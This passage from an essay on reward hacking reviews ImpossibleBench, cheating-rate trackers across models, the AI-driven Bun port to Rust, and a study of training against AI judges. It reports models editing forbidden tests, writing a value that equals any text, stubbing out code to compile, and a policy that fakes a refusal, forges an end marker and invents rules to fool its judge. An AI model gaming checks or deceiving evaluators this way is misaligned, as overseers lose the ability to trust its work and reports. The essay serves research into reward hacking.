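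The objection does predict more honest errors among passing programs as tasks get harder, which is the pattern that Stroebl and colleagues found.

The most direct prediction is that a search for code that passes a test suite will exploit the tests. Test suites have a good record on code by people who were trying to fix the problem, hardly any of whom wrote code only to pass the tests. A search that keeps any code that passes can also keep code that doesn't fix the problem.

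Adding tests is therefore only a partial remedy. It catches more unintentional errors, but tests can't check whether documentation is clear, and a program with access to the tests can be fitted to a thousand of them just as well as to ten.

A model can exploit a test without intending to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a case that Robert Feldt published in 1998. An evolutionary algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best-scoring ones, was searching for ways to land a simulated aircraft. It found a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and became zero, which earned a perfect score. The algorithm could not have intended to deceive anyone. The case also illustrates edge instantiation, since the winning landing used a force that no engineer would have thought to rule out.

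### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is usually hard to tell how often a language model exploits a test, because honest solutions and exploits both pass. Zhong and colleagues made honest solutions impossible by taking existing programming tasks and changing the tests to contradict the written specification. For instance, the specification might describe a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. In the earlier formula for the intended share, this sets the rate of intended passes, $a$, to zero, so the pass rate equals the rate of unintended passes, $b$.

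ImpossibleBench adapted 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified. Each task had a *one-off* version, with a single wrong expected answer, and a *conflicting* version, in which two tests contradicted each other. In the main experiments, agents were instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed.

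GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions had forbidden, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. GPT-5 once matched two different expected answers by writing a special value that counted as equal to any text, a trick that people writing tests for human code would have no reason to check for.

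The rates depended heavily on the conditions. The table shows some of the changes that Zhong and colleagues tried, all on conflicting tasks.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of looser ones | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
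| The same option | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback, instead of one | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |

Only the last row concerns the amount of search. Letting agents see which tests had failed and try again raised the cheating rate by five percentage points. It also raised the pass rate on the original, uncorrupted tasks from 80% to 83%. More attempts therefore favoured exploits, consistent with the objection, but the instructions and the option to stop had much larger effects on cheating. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

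Here, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, which seems to contradict the earlier evidence that they cheat more as tasks get harder. But none of these tasks could be completed honestly, so extra difficulty could only make cheating harder. An agent has to understand a large program before it can subvert one of its tests.

How far this applies to ordinary programming depends on how often real tests require the wrong thing. Few contradict the specification outright, but some are too narrow. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests attached to a human fix can be too strict, because their author wrote them to check that fix, not every valid solution. Such a test fails a correct program that works differently and passes one fitted to the test. This alone weakens the optimistic argument, since novel outputs are the most likely to be wrongly rejected.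 The problem may be uncommon, though. METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the SWE-bench tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue.

### Different models on the same scenarios

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that measures, among other things, how often agents cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results, which cover the same 25 scenarios for every model.

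| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost eighty times the lowest, even though the scenarios and their loopholes were the same. If every cheating run passed, along with half of the others, about 98% of GPT-6.2 Astra's passes would be honest, compared with 23% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Someone who knew only that a criterion had loopholes could not have predicted either figure. The objection concludes that a pass is weaker evidence about intent, but this depends on a premise about how the generator tends to behave, which evidently varies a great deal.

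Training seems to account for much of the variation. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when they are rewarded for satisfying a check whether or not they have done the work. The UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to read the full record of each evaluation run and flag any action that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, substantially affect cheating, and that raw capability alone doesn't explain it.

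This is encouraging for optimists, because it means developers can reduce exploitation without first writing a perfect test. But if training against a loose check teaches a model to exploit it, more training of that kind could bring the exploitation back. A low rate today applies only to the model version tested.

The comparison varies the model, so it can't show what happens when people search harder. Nobody held the model fixed while varying the number of attempts, the length of the work or the strength of selection. If each run of GPT-6.2 Astra independently had a 0.8% chance of cheating, a hundred runs on a task would include at least one cheat about 55% of the time, and a selection rule that happened to favour the cheat would pick it. The cheating rate may also differ between scenarios. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a model that cheats in 20% of runs on one scenario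 and never on the others, and the average would then badly understate the risk for tasks resembling that scenario.

Cheating rates also vary with the choice of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker. It still had the lowest rate on CheatBench, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Grok had 78%.

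### A million lines that mostly worked

The port of Bun is probably the optimist's best case in software. Bun runs and packages JavaScript code, and its developers had written most of it in a language called Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that prevents many kinds of memory error. At times 64 copies of the model worked at once. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the port took 11 days and cost about $165,000, and estimates that three engineers would have needed roughly a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model and owns Bun.

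The search was intensive. The agents ran the tests, read the failures, changed the code and repeated this until nothing failed. This kind of feedback can lead a search to an exploit, and one appeared early. When the goal was to get the code to compile (that is, to be accepted as a valid program), Claude began replacing the functions that didn't compile with stubs, which are empty stand-ins that compile but do nothing.

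Sumner also had other criteria. Separate copies of the model reviewed every change. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the change was wrong. Sumner added a rule that they should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the stubs stopped within hours. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks on each of the main platforms, and because it is written in TypeScript, it could run unchanged on the new version. Sumner merged the port only once the whole suite passed on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted.

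By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one), or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. The team had fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig release. Anthropic had been shipping it inside Claude Code, its coding tool, since June, and Sumner reports that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) checked an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

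Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, a check on an assumption runs in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent Claude chose is removed from the version users get, and in one place the removed check included a step the program needed. In another case, Claude left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

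The temporary value is a little like the stubs, but the other regressions Sumner describes look like honest errors. The suite had a long record with the Zig program, so we would expect it to miss errors where Rust differs from Zig, and that is where the port broke. Other kinds of checks helped find what the suite had missed. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and set up *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A hundred billion runs of the parts that read code and data files led to about 15 fixes.

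This success may not carry over to more novel work. The port was enormous, but Bun was meant to behave as it had before. The old program was therefore an almost complete statement of what people wanted, and reviewers could compare the two versions line by line. Someone who asks for a program that has never existed has no original to compare it with, and probably no suite with a million checks.

### Training against AI judges

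Essays, advice and conversation have no test suite, so developers increasingly train language models against other language models that act as judges. Some judges give a score straight away, while others, called reasoning judges, write out their thinking first and usually do better on benchmarks for judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning also makes judges better to train against.

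The researchers used a fairly strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a gold standard. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family on those scores. The reasoning judges normally also learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three small language models, the policies, to earn high scores from these judges, and used the gold standard to check the results.

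The policies learned to earn almost the highest possible score from nearly every judge, but their gold-standard scores did not follow the same pattern. The agreement figures in the table run up to 100 and were measured on ordinary answers, before any policy had trained against the judge.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falling |
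| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with a written marking guide | 89.7 | Falling |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning it developed by itself | 85.1 | Falling |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | Rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | Rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the gold-standard score would keep rising during training with that judge. The smaller reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did, yet only the smaller one kept the score rising. Using a larger judge without reasoning delayed the decline in the score but never prevented it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

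Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of the successful policies trained with a reasoning judge and found that it had stopped answering. Asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change to succeed, it refused, saying that the platform's rules forbade it. It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule banning essays of exactly this kind. It used the same strategy in all 100 examples they inspected.

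This is the clearest case of edge instantiation I can think of, since the highest-scoring response to a request for an essay contained no essay. It also fits extremal Goodhart, because the judges had learned from ordinary answers by various models, and presumably few of those answers included a forged rule and a review of themselves.

The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy had started as Llama-3.1-8B, a small and rather old model. On creative writing it beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a second version, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86% there, about level with OpenAI's o3. That version added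 requirements to the user's request that its own answer happened to meet, and GPT-4.1 tended to judge the other answer by them. Policies built on two other base models did much worse on Arena-Hard, so the transfer isn't automatic.

Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges exploited faults that the gold standard didn't share, so the gold-standard score fell and revealed the problem. A judge that had copied the gold standard's reasoning probably also copied some of its weaknesses, and a policy that found those weaknesses could exploit both. An engineer watching the gold-standard score would have stopped training against the worse judge in time, but continued training against the better one.

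The models found this strategy only after a large search. In training with the reasoning judges, the gold-standard score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, apparently when the models found the strategy. Each step used at least a thousand answers, so a model wrote at least 700,000 answers before this happened. Someone picking the best of 32 answers from the original model would have been unlikely to see a forged policy.

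People could easily see what the judges missed. Anyone who asks for an essay can tell that they haven't received one, which gives some support to Millidge and Leike. Getting the judge to recognize this was harder. Before the main experiments, Liu and colleagues had added warnings about manipulative answers to the judge's instructions, because earlier policies had tried similar things. After seeing the new strategy, they rewrote the instructions to describe it specifically, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect it.
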